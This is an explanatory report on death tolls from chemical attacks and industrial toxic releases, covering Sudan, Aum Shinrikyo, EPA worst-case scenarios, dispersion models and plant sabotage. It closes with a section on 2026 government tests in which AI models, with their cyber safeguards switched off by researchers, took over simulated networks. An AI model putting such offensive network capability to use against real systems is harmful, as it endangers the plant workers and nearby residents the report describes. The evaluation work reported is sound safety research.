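AFP's *Sudan army used chlorine twice in Khartoum area attacks in 2024* (2025) notes that the United States imposed sanctions on Sudan's government over chemical weapons in June 2025 but did not specify where or when the army had used them. In October 2025, France 24 published evidence of two chlorine attacks north of Khartoum in September 2024, one at a military base and one at the Al-Jaili oil refinery, both held by the Rapid Support Forces. Human Rights Watch's *Disturbing Reports of Sudan's Military Using Chlorine Gas* (2025) confirms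 the locations of the videos, which show chlorine containers beside small craters and a yellow-green cloud.

A team of former OPCW officials later interviewed eight witnesses, and Euronews published the team's report in September 2026. Two witnesses said that about 20 refinery workers developed acute breathing problems. The team found credible evidence of exposure to toxic chemicals but could not identify the substance or conclude that it came from a weapon. The same month, The Washington Post reported on documents pointing to a stockpile of 290 chemical munitions and to chlorine that importers had originally bought for civilian use. allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan Over Chemical Weapons* (2026) summarises both investigations.

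Sudan's government denies all the allegations. An internal inquiry found "no evidence" of chemical contamination in Khartoum state, according to Arab News' *Sudan army used chlorine twice in Khartoum area attacks in 2024*. In November 2026 the Sudanese delegation told the OPCW's annual conference that a national committee was examining the allegations (allAfrica, *Sudan Participates in 31st Conference of States Parties to Chemical Weapons Convention*, 2026). Sputnik (2026), the Russian state news agency, reported that the OPCW's head offered technical help with an investigation.

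There is fairly strong evidence that somebody released chlorine at these sites, but the evidence about casualties comes from only two witnesses to a single incident, and none of these investigations documents a death. The refinery clinic's records, if they survive, could show how many workers fell ill and when.

### Matsumoto and the chlorine bombs in Iraq

Two campaigns dominate the record of chemical attacks by groups other than governments. The first was by Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway. On 27 June 1994, nine months before that attack, its members released sarin in a residential area of Matsumoto.

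Sources give five, seven or eight deaths at Matsumoto. Seven people died in the days after the attack, and an eighth, who never recovered, died in 2008. The National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024) gives five, counting residents of one apartment building. The number of people injured is less certain. Hospitals admitted 54 people, and doctors treated 272 on the day of the attack, including eight rescuers. *The Tokyo subway sarin attack has long-term effects on survivors* gives a total of about 660 injured.

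The second campaign was in Iraq, where insurgents added chlorine to a series of truck bombs in the first half of 2007. News reports attributed roughly 100 deaths to these bombings, but US military officials said that the explosions had caused most of them. In the clearest case, on 16 March, three bombs in Anbar province made about 350 people ill and killed two. The chlorine sent several hundred people to doctors over the whole campaign but added few deaths, perhaps none in some attacks. A count of deaths in "chlorine attacks" that includes all 100 therefore mostly counts people killed by explosives.

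### Tokyo, 20 March 1995

Writers on chemical terrorism cite the Tokyo attack more than any other. Aum had far more money and scientific talent than most terrorist groups. It employed chemists with advanced degrees, and the National Academies say its capability would normally require state backing. Its members released sarin on several subway trains during the morning rush hour, and people fell ill at at least 15 stations.

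Early accounts gave 11 or 12 deaths. The Tokyo police later counted 13, and a fourteenth victim died in 2020 after 25 years of severe disability. For the injured, the counts vary much more:

| Count | People |
|---|---|
| Filed an injury report with the police | 6,226 |
| Became ill, by one common estimate | About 5,500 |
| Went to a hospital, according to the National Academies | 3,227 |
| Moderately affected | 980 |
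| Admitted to hospital | 493 |
| Severely injured | 54 |

In *Deliberate chemical attack*, Byers (2014) gives the figures for moderate and severe injuries, and *Modelling Mass Casualty Decontamination Systems Informed by Field Exercise Data* gives the estimate of 5,500. Including the 12 deaths Byers reports, about 1,050 people were moderately affected or worse, about a fifth of the more than 5,000 who sought help.

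The other four-fifths included people with mild poisoning and people the gas had never reached. Sarin produces many mild cases because it affects the eyes at very low doses. The dose that constricts the pupils of half the people exposed is about a twenty-fifth of the dose that would kill half of them. Many others were understandably frightened. The National Academies quote a newspaper as saying that the hospitals coped well with the truly injured but struggled with a "monsoon of psychogenic patients", meaning people whose symptoms came from fear.

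Poor communication made this worse. A police laboratory had identified sarin by 11 that morning, but nobody told the hospitals, and their staff learned it from television. A doctor who had treated the Matsumoto victims recognised the symptoms in news footage and called to advise them. By then, patients' clothing had exposed more than 200 ambulance and hospital workers to sarin. In records from three hospitals, 164 of the 920 survivors treated that day, or 18%, were medical staff or rescuers.

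The Tokyo sarin attack caused about one death for every 400 people who sought care and one for every 38 hospital admissions. Both rates are far lower than in the chlorine leak at Graniteville, but this doesn't mean chlorine is more poisonous than sarin. People who breathed the gas at Graniteville often inhaled a lot of it, whereas very many of those in the Tokyo attack received a small dose or none. Some people with small doses still had lasting problems, which a support organisation has tracked through yearly health checks.

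### Near miss, or proof of difficulty?

Jonathan Tucker, a specialist on chemical and biological weapons, drew a pessimistic lesson from these numbers in *Chemical/Biological Terrorism* (1996), arguing that only flaws in the attack had prevented tens of thousands of casualties on the Tokyo subway, which carried more than five million passengers a day. Others have drawn the opposite lesson.

Fifty thousand casualties would include about 120 deaths at Tokyo's ratio of deaths to people seeking care, and about 8,000 at the ratio in the Syrian network's figures for Ghouta. The near-miss argument therefore does not by itself imply thousands of deaths, though people who repeat it often assume it does.

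Sceptics think the flaws were no accident. Spiked's *Lack of nerve gas* (2002) quotes David Tucker, a different researcher from Jonathan Tucker, who pointed out that Aum was richer and better staffed than any other terrorist group had been and "still had little to show for its efforts". The cult had turned to gas only after its attempts with biological agents failed. Jonathan Tucker partly agreed with the sceptics, judging in the introduction to *Toxic Terror*, a collection of case studies, that the attack had probably killed fewer people than a conventional bombing would have.

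On both readings, the Tokyo attack could have killed more people, but they differ on whether another group should expect to kill many more. Aum's other attacks suggest it should not. The National Academies count ten chemical attacks between 1990 and 1995, and known deaths from all of them total about 23. If bad luck explained the low toll in Tokyo, one of the other attacks might have killed many more people. But several were attempts to murder one person, so the cult had fewer than ten chances at mass killing.

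Sarin killed around a thousand people in one night at Ghouta. This is the best evidence that the low toll in Tokyo reflects what Aum managed to do with sarin rather than a limit of the agent itself. That doesn't mean a terrorist group could have matched the Ghouta attack, since the attackers there had the weapons and training of an army.

The predictions that followed the Tokyo attack have not come true. After the attack, the terrorism researcher Bruce Hoffman said the world had "definitely crossed a threshold", in a report that The Moscow Times headlined *Tokyo Attack the First of Many*. After the anthrax letters of 2001, several senior American figures predicted a mass-casualty attack with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years, according to *A Review of the Question of WMD Terrorism*. More than 30 years after Tokyo, no non-state group is known to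 have killed as many people with a toxic gas. One explanation is that such attacks are difficult, but police have also stopped some plots, and most terrorist groups have preferred guns and bombs, which are more reliable.

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led a detailed study of Aum, argued in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) that chemical weapons were more accessible to terrorists than biological ones. That fits Aum's record, since its chemical attacks killed people and its biological ones did not. But his conclusion does little to show whether a chemical attack could kill thousands.

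The Tokyo attack is therefore strong evidence that money and trained chemists do not guarantee a high death toll, but much weaker evidence about the most harm a non-state group could do, because almost everything known about that is based on one organisation.

### The tolls side by side

The table also includes an attack aimed at one person. In 2018 Russian agents poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok, one of a family of very potent nerve agents. Skripal, his daughter and a police officer survived. Dawn Sturgess, a local woman with no connection to them, came into contact with the discarded poison months later and died.

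Lists of chemical attacks usually leave out the Nazi gas chambers, where a state murdered far more people with poison gas than died in all the attacks below combined. They also leave out Jonestown in Guyana, where more than 900 members of an American religious group died in 1978, most of them from cyanide. Neither case involved gas released among people who were free to leave, so neither can be used to predict the effects of a release in a town.

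| Event | Attacker | Chemical | Deaths | Injured or treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First World War, 1915–18 | Several states | Many | About 91,000 | About 1.2 million |
| Ypres, 22 April 1915 | Germany | Chlorine | 800–1,400 | Probably 1,000–2,000 |
| Halabja, 1988 | Iraq | Mustard and nerve agents | 3,200–5,000 | 7,000–10,000 |
| Matsumoto, 1994 | Aum Shinrikyo | Sarin | 8 | 270–660 |
| Tokyo, 1995 | Aum Shinrikyo | Sarin | 13–14 | About 1,000 moderately or severely hurt; over 5,000 sought care |
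| Iraq, 2007 (series) | Insurgents | Chlorine with explosives | About 100, mostly from blast | At least several hundred |
| Ghouta, 2013 | Syria | Sarin | About 900–1,400 | 3,600–5,900 |
| Kafr Zeita, 2016 | Syria | Chlorine | None reported | 35 named, dozens more affected |
| Khan Shaykhun, 2017 | Syria | Sarin | 83–100 | About 300 or more |
| Douma, 2018 | Syria | Chlorine | 43 | Dozens |
| Salisbury, 2018 | Russia | Novichok | 1 | 4 |
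| Al-Jaili, Sudan, 2024 (alleged) | Sudan's army | Possibly chlorine | None documented | About 20 |

States carried out every attack that killed more than a thousand people at once. The attack on Halabja certainly killed that many, and those on Ghouta and Ypres probably did. Most state attacks killed far fewer. The highest toll from poison alone in an attack by a non-state group is 14, in Tokyo, about a hundredth of the upper estimate for Ghouta.

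## Why estimates differ: from people living nearby to people killed

As of December 2019, 83 American facilities had worst-case scenarios on file with the government in which an accident could reach an area with a million or more residents. Bhopal, the deadliest industrial release on record, probably killed fewer than 10,000 people in its first days. These figures are compatible because the first is based on how many people live nearby and the second on how many died. Forecasting deaths from the number of people living nearby takes several steps, and modest disagreements at each step account for much of the spread in published estimates.

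### How a facility works out its worst case

The figure of 83 comes from plans that companies file under the EPA's Risk Management Program. After Bhopal, Congress passed a 1986 law that required companies to tell local emergency planners which dangerous chemicals they held, but according to the Congressional Research Service, it did not require anyone to assess or reduce the danger. Congress went further in 1990 by amending the Clean Air Act, after the EPA had collected data on chemical accidents in the United States. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (1996) set out the detailed requirements, and the first plans were due in June 1999. The program covers 77 toxic and 63 flammable chemicals, and applies to any fixed site that holds more than a set amount of one of them.

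For a toxic gas, a company works out its worst-case release scenario in four steps:

1. It finds the largest quantity that could escape if one vessel or pipe failed, and normally assumes that all of it gets out within 10 minutes.
2. It assumes unfavourable weather, which the EPA specifies. It may assume better weather only if its records show that conditions were never that bad in the previous three years.
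3. It calculates how far the gas would travel before its concentration fell to the toxic endpoint.
4. It draws a full circle of that radius around the point of release and counts everyone who lives inside.

Companies can count the effect of passive barriers, such as a wall that holds back a spill, but not of equipment that has to operate during the release, such as an automatic valve. Real releases are often slower than the rule assumes. The rail car that leaked in West Virginia in 2016 took two and a half hours to empty, and the car at Graniteville was still leaking days after the crash.

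The count of residents is also simple. Companies can take it from the census, and EPA's *Methods to identify affected populations* confirms that they need not survey anyone. They report the result to two significant figures, according to EPA's *How must an owner estimate the population when defining off-site impacts?*

This approach suits the EPA's purposes. The agency wanted officials and residents to learn about nearby hazards and to press companies to reduce them. It also uses the circle to sort facilities. A process gets the lightest requirements if no members of the public are inside its circle and it has had no recent accident with effects off site. For both purposes, it is safer to draw the circle too large, which wastes some planning effort, than too small, which may leave people without a warning.

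Most facilities must also describe a less extreme accident, called an "alternative" scenario. The EPA had proposed the name "more likely" scenario, but changed it because catastrophic releases are rare and the old name suggested that one was bound to happen. Journalists and campaigners have generally quoted the worst case instead.

### Why the circle is not a death toll

The count of 83 comes from *RMP Facilities in the United States as of December 2019*, a memo to the House homeland security committee by two Congressional Research Service analysts (Gottron and Shea, 2020). They caution that a single release is unlikely to physically affect everyone in the circle, even in a worst-case accident. Their caution covers any physical effect, so the number of deaths would be lower still.

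The main reason is that a cloud covers only part of the circle. If it spread over a 30-degree slice, for example, it would miss eleven-twelfths of the area. In 2004, Homeland Security used a wedge instead of the full circle, and the number of facilities estimated to endanger a million or more people fell from 123 to two, even though the department also assumed that all the chemicals on a site escaped at once.

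The toxic endpoint matters at least as much. For most chemicals, the EPA uses a level set by the American Industrial Hygiene Association, a professional body for workplace health. Nearly everyone should be able to breathe gas at that level for up to an hour without serious or lasting harm, and without symptoms that would keep them from escaping. For chlorine, the level is 3 parts per million. The National Academies list 293 parts per million, about a hundred times as much, as the concentration that killed half of a group of rats in an hour. People at the edge of the circle are therefore exposed to far less than a lethal dose.

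If gas concentration fell with the square of distance, doubling the distance would cut it to a quarter. The concentration would be a hundred times the endpoint at a tenth of the circle's radius, and a circle that small has only 1% of the area. Real clouds don't follow so neat a rule, but the example explains why a release with a very large circle can kill few people.

The Congressional Research Service notes that many facilities with chlorine in 90-ton rail cars reported worst-case distances of 14 miles or more. The release at Graniteville provides a rough check on those distances. The car that broke open there was the same size, though only about two-thirds of its load escaped. The gas severely bleached plants for only about a kilometre. A full circle of that radius would have about one five-hundredth of the area of a circle with a 14-mile radius.

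The distances also vary widely. The median for a worst-case toxic release was 1.6 miles, but some facilities reported 25 miles. A 25-mile circle has more than 200 times the area of a 1.6-mile one, so a few facilities with very long distances produce the largest population figures.

The calculation also leaves out shelter, evacuation and medical care. Gottron and Shea note that the scenarios do not account for emergency measures by the facility or by others.

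The census count is too low in one respect, because it covers people only where they live. Eight of the nine people who died at Graniteville were at work. Companies must note schools, hospitals and large workplaces inside the circle, but the EPA does not require them to count the people there. The total would therefore include someone asleep 14 miles away but omit a night-shift worker at the mill next door who lived outside the circle.

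### The objection that the worst case is too small

Some critics argue that the official worst-case scenario understates the possible harm. Because it covers one failure, it leaves out the rest of the chemicals on the site. About 250 facilities reported having a hundred times the amount their scenario covered. The Congressional Research Service concludes that a method designed for accidents may understate the worst consequences of a terrorist attack.

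This is a fair criticism of the method, though a ratio of a hundred is probably not as bad as it sounds. A site can reach it by keeping very large stocks, or by keeping ordinary stocks in many small containers, as a warehouse might. In the second case, the failure of one container releases little, so the circle is small. The ratio alone can't show which sites are dangerous, or whether the rest of the stock could escape in the same event.

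Even if it did, the number of people living in the circle would still be a poor guide to deaths. Under the simplified rule above, ten times as much gas reaches a given concentration over ten times the area, so deaths might rise about tenfold if people are spread evenly. If the number of residents in the original circle is thousands of times the likely number of deaths, it would still be hundreds of times too high after a tenfold rise in deaths. The objection is a good reason to raise the estimate of deaths at some sites, but not to replace it with the population figure.

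The program has other gaps that matter for this comparison. According to the Office of Management and Budget's regulatory agenda, the latest proposal to change the rules would not address deliberate releases, unlisted chemicals or releases from vehicles. The national totals therefore exclude releases from rail cars on the main line, including two of the best-documented American chlorine accidents, at Graniteville and Macdona.

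### From 123 facilities to 83

The national totals have fallen since the early 2000s, especially for facilities with the largest populations nearby. The table compares the early counts with Gottron and Shea's.

| Residents within worst-case range | Early 2000s | December 2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million or more | At least 123 | 83 | About −33% |
| 100,000 or more | More than 700 | 445 | About −36% |
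| 10,000 or more | At least 3,000 | 2,590 | About −14% |
| 1,000 or more | More than 7,000 | 6,665 | About −5% |

The rows overlap, so the 83 facilities in the first row also appear in all the others. The comparison is rough because the early figures are rounded minimums, and the one in the last row comes from a Justice Department analysis of toxic chemicals alone, whereas Gottron and Shea counted whichever scenario affected the most people, toxic or flammable.

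The program had 11,983 facilities in December 2019. Of these, 5,318 (44%) had fewer than 1,000 people in range, and the 83 made up less than 1%. Some entries were out of date because 365 facilities, none of them among the 83, had missed the deadline to renew their plans. Those facilities may have closed or given up the chemical.

The fall is more impressive than it looks, because the US population grew by about a sixth over the same period, which would have pushed some facilities over the million mark. Some water works and manufacturers switched to safer chemicals or kept less on site, which probably explains part of the fall, but how much can't be determined from the totals. A facility can also shrink its circle without reducing its total stock. The scenario covers only one vessel, so a company that replaces a large tank with several small ones reports a shorter distance. This usually improves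 safety, because a single failure then releases less, but it doesn't answer the objection that more than one vessel might fail.

Gottron and Shea's memo appears to be the latest national count of this kind. More recent figures describe the whole population instead. The EPA estimated for its 2024 rule that about 131 million people live within three miles of a covered facility. The environmental law group Earthjustice puts the number living in worst-case zones at 177 million in *Trump Administration Moves to Redo Chemical Disasters Safety Protections*. Three miles is farther than the median toxic scenario reaches but much less than the longest ones do, so the EPA figure includes some people outside the worst-case zones and omits many more inside them. The 1998 figure of 41 million was narrower than either, because it covered only people with a dangerous manufacturer in their own ZIP code. Because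 the three figures use different definitions, the increase from 41 million to 177 million does not show that the danger has quadrupled since 1998.

Earthjustice also supplies the best illustration of how far such figures are from deaths. In September 2026, Earthjustice's *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention* put the number of Americans living under the threat at over 175 million. It then gave the harm that companies had reported since 2004 from more than 2,800 incidents at covered facilities:

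| Outcome | People |
|---|---|
| Died | 113 |
| Injured, admitted to hospital or sought immediate treatment | 20,150 |
| Evacuated or sheltered | 764,019 |

That is about five deaths a year, and in total roughly one for every 1.5 million people said to be under threat. The deaths include workers, and fires and explosions, rather than poisoning, probably caused some of them. Earthjustice cites the figures to argue for stricter rules. That is reasonable, because five deaths a year are worth preventing and the record contains no true worst case. But the figure of 175 million people under threat can't be used to estimate how many a worst case would kill.

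The EPA tightened its accident prevention rules in 2017, reversed most of the new prevention requirements in 2019 and tightened the rules again in 2024. In February 2026 it proposed to undo much of the 2024 rule. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) would no longer require existing refineries and chemical plants to study safer technologies, and would either abolish compulsory outside audits or limit them. The EPA would also publish some hazard information itself, instead of requiring facilities to give it to people who ask. It estimates that the changes would save more than $230 million a year and argues that no specific data show that the requirements reduce accidents.

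The EPA took comments until 11 May and received about 31,000, according to its *Risk Management Program (RMP) Rule*. In *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule late in the year, but none seems to have appeared by early December. Until one does, the 2024 rule stands. The proposal deals with accident prevention, emergency preparedness and access to information, and would not change the worst-case calculation. If the EPA adopts it, accidents could become more or less common, but the circle for a given tank would stay the same size.

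### From a million residents to 25 deaths, or 2,500

The table below follows one imaginary facility with a million people in its circle. All the percentages are invented, and each applies to the row above it.

| Stage | Low estimate | Middle estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents in the circle | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Under the cloud | 50,000 (5%) | 100,000 (10%) | 250,000 (25%) |
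| Exposed to a harmful amount | 5,000 (10%) | 20,000 (20%) | 100,000 (40%) |
| Killed | 25 (0.5%) | 200 (1%) | 2,500 (2.5%) |

Each percentage in the high column is at most two and a half times the one in the middle column, and each percentage in the low column is at least half the middle one. Two careful analysts could easily disagree by that much. One might expect a narrow cloud and the other a wide one, or one might assume that most people are indoors with the windows shut. Because the percentages are multiplied together, these differences compound, and the high estimate is a hundred times the low one. In the middle column, the population at risk is 5,000 times the number of deaths.

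Real events can help check only the last percentage. At Graniteville, about 1.5% of those who died or sought care were killed. At Bhopal, a toll of 2,500 would be about 0.5% of the people in the affected wards, and the recorded death rate in the two worst wards was 2.2%. In the Tokyo sarin attack, deaths were about 0.25% of those who sought care. These percentages have different denominators, so they can't confirm the invented range, but they suggest it is reasonable for a whole exposed population. Within a small area close to the source, the share killed could be far higher.

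A second method gives a similar answer. By the simplified distance rule, about 1% of the million residents, or 10,000, live close enough for the gas to reach the concentration that killed half the rats. If the cloud covers a tenth of that circle, it reaches 1,000 of them. If they all stood outside for an hour and people were as vulnerable as rats, about half, or 500, would die. Most people would be indoors or would leave, so the toll would probably be in the low hundreds. The agreement with the middle column is partly luck, but both methods give a death toll thousands of times smaller than the population figure.

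Neither method sets an upper limit. A facility with crowded housing against its fence, as was roughly the case at Bhopal, would have far more than 1% of nearby residents in the inner circle. The percentages are also linked, because a bigger release tends to cover more ground, expose more of the people under it and kill a larger share of them. The extreme columns are therefore more likely than they would be if the percentages varied independently.

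How official figures define casualties can change an estimate almost as much as the physics of the release. The government's chlorine planning scenario has 17,500 deaths and 100,000 casualties, who could be either hospital admissions or people seeking care. At Graniteville's rates, 100,000 admissions would mean about 12,500 deaths, which makes the scenario's death toll look reasonable. If the 100,000 are people seeking care, the same method gives only about 1,500 deaths, and the scenario's toll looks more than ten times too high.

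### Do the computer models predict too much?

Analysts who want something better than a circle use a dispersion model, a program that calculates how a cloud spreads and thins over time. Chlorine requires a special kind of model because the gas is heavier than air and stays close to the ground at first. If these models overestimate the hazard, any death estimates based on them will also be too high.

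There is good reason to suspect that some part of the calculation exaggerates. In a 2008 comparison, Steven Hanna and colleagues ran six widely used models on the chlorine rail accidents at Festus, Macdona and Graniteville. Given the same assumed release, the models broadly agreed about the cloud. But nobody had measured the gas near the wrecks, so the comparison could show that the models were consistent but not that they were right. The main outside check was the number of victims, which models often greatly overstate, as Chang and colleagues noted.

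The US government paid for large outdoor experiments partly to find out why. In the Jack Rabbit trials, scientists released chlorine in the Utah desert and measured it as it spread. In 2021, Thomas Mazzola, Hanna and colleagues reported a comparison of 17 models with measurements from the second series, held in 2015 and 2016. Most models predicted peak concentrations to within roughly a factor of two or three. Some did worse, but the group as a whole did not greatly overestimate the amount of gas measured.

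The models seem to predict fairly well how gas spreads through open air when scientists know how much escaped and how fast. The excess deaths therefore more likely come from other parts of a casualty estimate. After an accident, analysts have to guess the rate of release, and if they assume the whole load entered the air at once, the modeled cloud will be stronger than the real one. Some chlorine also never gets far because it reacts with plants, soil and other materials. At Macdona, at least two-thirds of the release turned into bleach. The desert trials provided little evidence about how much chlorine is lost to vegetation, because hardly any grew there.

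The final step, estimating deaths from the concentration of gas, may be the least reliable. Nobody can test lethal doses on people, so toxicologists rely on animal tests and a few old accidents, and their published formulas for chlorine give results that differ severalfold. Many calculations also assume that people stand still outdoors until the cloud has gone, but at Graniteville some of the mill's night shift stayed inside for hours and survived.

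Accuracy to within a factor of two or three is respectable for a dispersion model, and an error of that size adds little to the uncertainty about deaths. Under the simplified distance rule, a model that doubles every concentration also doubles the area of the lethal zone, and so roughly doubles the deaths. The three invented percentages in the worked example produced a range fifty times as wide. Better cloud models would therefore narrow the published estimates only slightly unless analysts also learned more about how fast tanks empty, where people are at the time and how much gas it takes to kill them.

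## Whether a deliberate release would be worse than an accident

Most of what is known about large toxic releases comes from accidents, because almost nobody has caused one on purpose. Analysts disagree about whether accidents are a fair guide to sabotage. Some think an attacker would do more harm than an accident would, while others think the death toll depends too much on factors outside the attacker's control.

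The National Research Council's *Terrorism and the Chemical Infrastructure* (2006) assumes that attackers would try to control as many variables as possible to increase casualties, which nobody does in an accident. But it notes that they could not fully control the weather, people's ability to shelter or the quality of the emergency response. It still says that major accidents could give a realistic estimate of an attack's effects.

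Another argument for caution concerns the design of chemical plants. Engineers install several layers of protection, such as alarms, automatic shutdown systems and equipment that neutralises escaping gas, so that a single failure usually stops production instead of releasing anything. If three safeguards each fail one time in ten, and independently, all three fail together one time in a thousand (these figures are invented). However, failures may not be independent when somebody is causing them. They weren't fully independent at Bhopal either, where poor maintenance had put several safety devices out of action before the leak began. In any case, most of these layers make a release less likely but do little to limit the deaths once gas has got past them.

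### How much difference intent could make

Accidents happen in whatever conditions exist at the time, so the average accident may be a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do. The worst accidents are a better guide because many things went wrong at once.

The six chlorine accidents of known size described earlier killed an average of nine people each, and the deadliest chlorine accident usually cited, at Zărnești, killed about 60. An attacker who could always match the worst accident would therefore kill about seven times as many people as the average accident did. That is a large difference, but far too small to turn dozens of deaths into tens of thousands. An attack might exceed this ratio, since the record may not include the worst possible accident.

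Chlorine has been released both by accident and as a weapon, so the two can be roughly compared. It killed far more people per tonne at Ypres than in accidents, which is the best evidence that intent can matter a great deal. However, the victims were troops without masks, and the weather still delayed the attack for weeks. In the Iraqi truck bombings and at Douma, the gas killed no more people than the worst chlorine accidents have. None of these attacks released gas from a chemical plant, so they don't show what sabotage of one would do.

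### Ten possible attacks in seventy years

The committee took its count of attacks on chemical facilities from the Critical Infrastructure Terrorist Incident Catalog, which covers November 1933 to March 2004. Ackerman, Bale and Moran (2004) reviewed the catalog's chemical cases for a US national laboratory in *Assessing Terrorist Motivations for Attacking Critical "Chemical" Infrastructure*. Only ten of the catalog's 1,874 incidents concern the chemical industry, and all ten date from 1965 or later.

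| Year | Country | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Uruguay | None specified |
| 1974 | Greece | Two killed, unknown number injured |
| 1983 | Peru | $30 million of property damage |
| 1984 | India (Bhopal) | Thousands killed and injured; probable accident |
| 1985 | Belgium | Property damage |
| 1985 | Australia | Property damage |
| 1986 | West Germany | None specified |
| 1989 | West Germany | None; police prevented the attack |
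| 1990 | United States | 17 killed, five injured; probable accident |
| 2004 | Saudi Arabia | Gunmen killed several people |

The list includes Bhopal only because of the unproven claim of sabotage, and the explosion in the United States because a group claimed responsibility for an accident. Without these two, eight attacks remain. The National Research Council says that only one confirmed attack had significant consequences, which it describes as property damage. This must be the attack in Peru. But two people died in the attack in Greece, and the gunmen in Saudi Arabia killed several more, so the Council seems to define "significant" narrowly.

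None of the eight is known to have released toxic gas. The two probable accidents killed far more people than all eight attacks combined.

Kosal (2007), in *Terrorism Targeting Industrial Chemical Facilities*, reviewed attacks by groups other than governments and found that most were aimed at the company rather than the chemicals it made, so the eight cases should not all be counted as failed attempts at mass poisoning. The group behind the Australian attack, for example, wanted revenge on Union Carbide for Bhopal but chose a plant that made batteries. Ackerman and colleagues list nine things terrorists might want from an attack on the chemical industry, including killing people, economic damage, publicity and a stronger position in negotiations.

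The ten cases also leave out plots that never led to an attack. The Congressional Research Service mentions two American cases from the late 1990s in which police arrested criminals before they could cause a release, one from a propane store and one from a gas refinery. Nobody can say how many people either release would have hurt.

### Plants hit in wartime

The catalogue covers only terrorist attacks, so it omits the heaviest attacks on chemical plants, which armies carried out. According to the Congressional Research Service, attackers during the war in Croatia in the 1990s tried to release chemicals from a fertiliser plant, several pesticide plants and a pharmaceutical factory that used ammonia and chlorine, all close to population centres. The briefing gives no casualty figures for these attacks, and no mass poisoning is known to have followed.

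Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led to more strikes of this kind. That March, shelling damaged an ammonia tank at a plant in the Sumy region. Ukrainian officials told people nearby to take shelter and reported one injured worker. At the end of May, a strike on a nitric acid tank in Severodonetsk sent a large coloured cloud over the city, again with no reports of mass deaths. In the best-documented strikes on Ukrainian chemical plants, explosives have killed people, but gas has not killed large numbers.

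These cases are some evidence because armies have much more destructive weapons than terrorists do. If damage to a chemical plant usually led to thousands of deaths, the two wars should have produced at least one clear example. But the wars differed from peacetime in ways that would have reduced casualties. Some plants had stopped production or removed dangerous stocks, and many residents had fled. The attackers' aims are often unclear, and an army that wants to capture a town has reasons to avoid releasing toxic chemicals there. Injuries from gas are also easy to miss among the many caused by shells.

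### The Saudi plant that shut down

In 2017 intruders broke into the computerised safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The system is designed to shut the plant down in dangerous conditions, and it did so. Nothing escaped and nobody was hurt. American prosecutors later charged an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute over the intrusion, which they said had caused two emergency shutdowns.

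Both sides of the dispute can cite this case. People who trust layers of protection can point out that the plant failed safely even while someone was interfering with it. Others worry that intruders reached a safety system at all, especially since prosecutors alleged that they wanted to be able to cause physical damage. The outcome supports the first view, but one shutdown isn't enough to tell how often other plants would also fail safely. The case provides almost no evidence about deaths, because there was no release.

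### What so few cases can show

Even if all eight attacks in the catalogue were serious attempts to release toxic gas, the lack of any success would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to 31%. If only two were serious, the rate could be as high as 78%. Ackerman and colleagues themselves call it "problematic" to draw conclusions from so few cases.

Such numbers can quickly go out of date. In 1999 John Parachini, of the institute that compiled the catalogue, described 105 American incidents involving chemical or biological weapons between 1900 and 1998 to Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service, they had killed only one person. Two years later the anthrax letters killed five people within a couple of months. Parachini was right about the past, but the low death toll over the previous century did not predict this change.

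The record is better evidence that attacks on chemical plants are rare. American facilities reported 1,913 accidents in five years, while the catalogue lists ten possible attacks worldwide in seventy years. It surely misses some, particularly small ones in countries with little press coverage, but it would have to miss a great many to close that gap. The reason attacks are rare is less clear. If plants are hard to damage badly, attacks should remain rare. If terrorists have simply preferred other targets, attacks could become more common as soon as those preferences change, and Ackerman and colleagues already saw signs in 2004 that al-Qaeda and several other groups were becoming interested in chemical plants.

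### Likelihood and severity

Much of the disagreement about sabotage comes from confusing how likely a release is with how many people it would kill. The Congressional Research Service considered the two separately, judging that the risk of an attack on any individual plant was extremely small but that the consequences could be severe. The US Justice Department concluded in 2000 that the risk of terrorists trying to cause an industrial release was "both real and credible". These judgments are compatible, and none includes an estimate of deaths.

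The two questions come together in a simple formula:

expected deaths per year = attempts per year × chance of success × deaths per successful release

If someone attempts a release once every ten years, each attempt has a 1% chance of success and each success kills 500 people (all invented figures), the average is half a death a year. If the chance of success rises to 10%, the average rises to five deaths a year. This tenfold increase would justify spending much more on prevention, although each successful release would still kill 500 people.

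AI systems that are good at breaking into computer networks could affect the first two terms by allowing more people to try or making each attempt more likely to succeed. They can't change how poisonous the gas is or how close people live to the plant. A more capable attacker might cause a larger release, but that would be a different event with a different toll.

### What the 2026 AI tests measured

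AI is quickly getting better at attacking networks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models took control of the network without human help in every completed run. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168.

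The test had important limits. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the researchers switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe the versions the public can use. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists others. The network was small, had no real users and ran entirely on the company's own premises, which is unusual today. It had automated protection, but no human or AI team responding to the attack. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The researchers did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

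More importantly for this comparison, the models only had to gain administrative control of computers. They did not have to affect physical equipment, let alone get past a chemical plant's safeguards. The Saudi case shows that breaking into computers can fall far short of causing a release, since those intruders reached a real plant's safety system and the result was a shutdown.

AISI has another range, Cooling Tower, that tests attacks on operational technology, the computers that run industrial equipment. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, failed to complete it. AISI cautioned that this did not prove the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the office part of the network. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, also from AISI, reports that a newer version of the model then completed the range in three of ten attempts.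 AI has therefore succeeded against more than office networks, but Cooling Tower had no active defenders, and the models began with access to the network. AISI says its evidence does not show how these abilities would carry over to defended systems in the real world.

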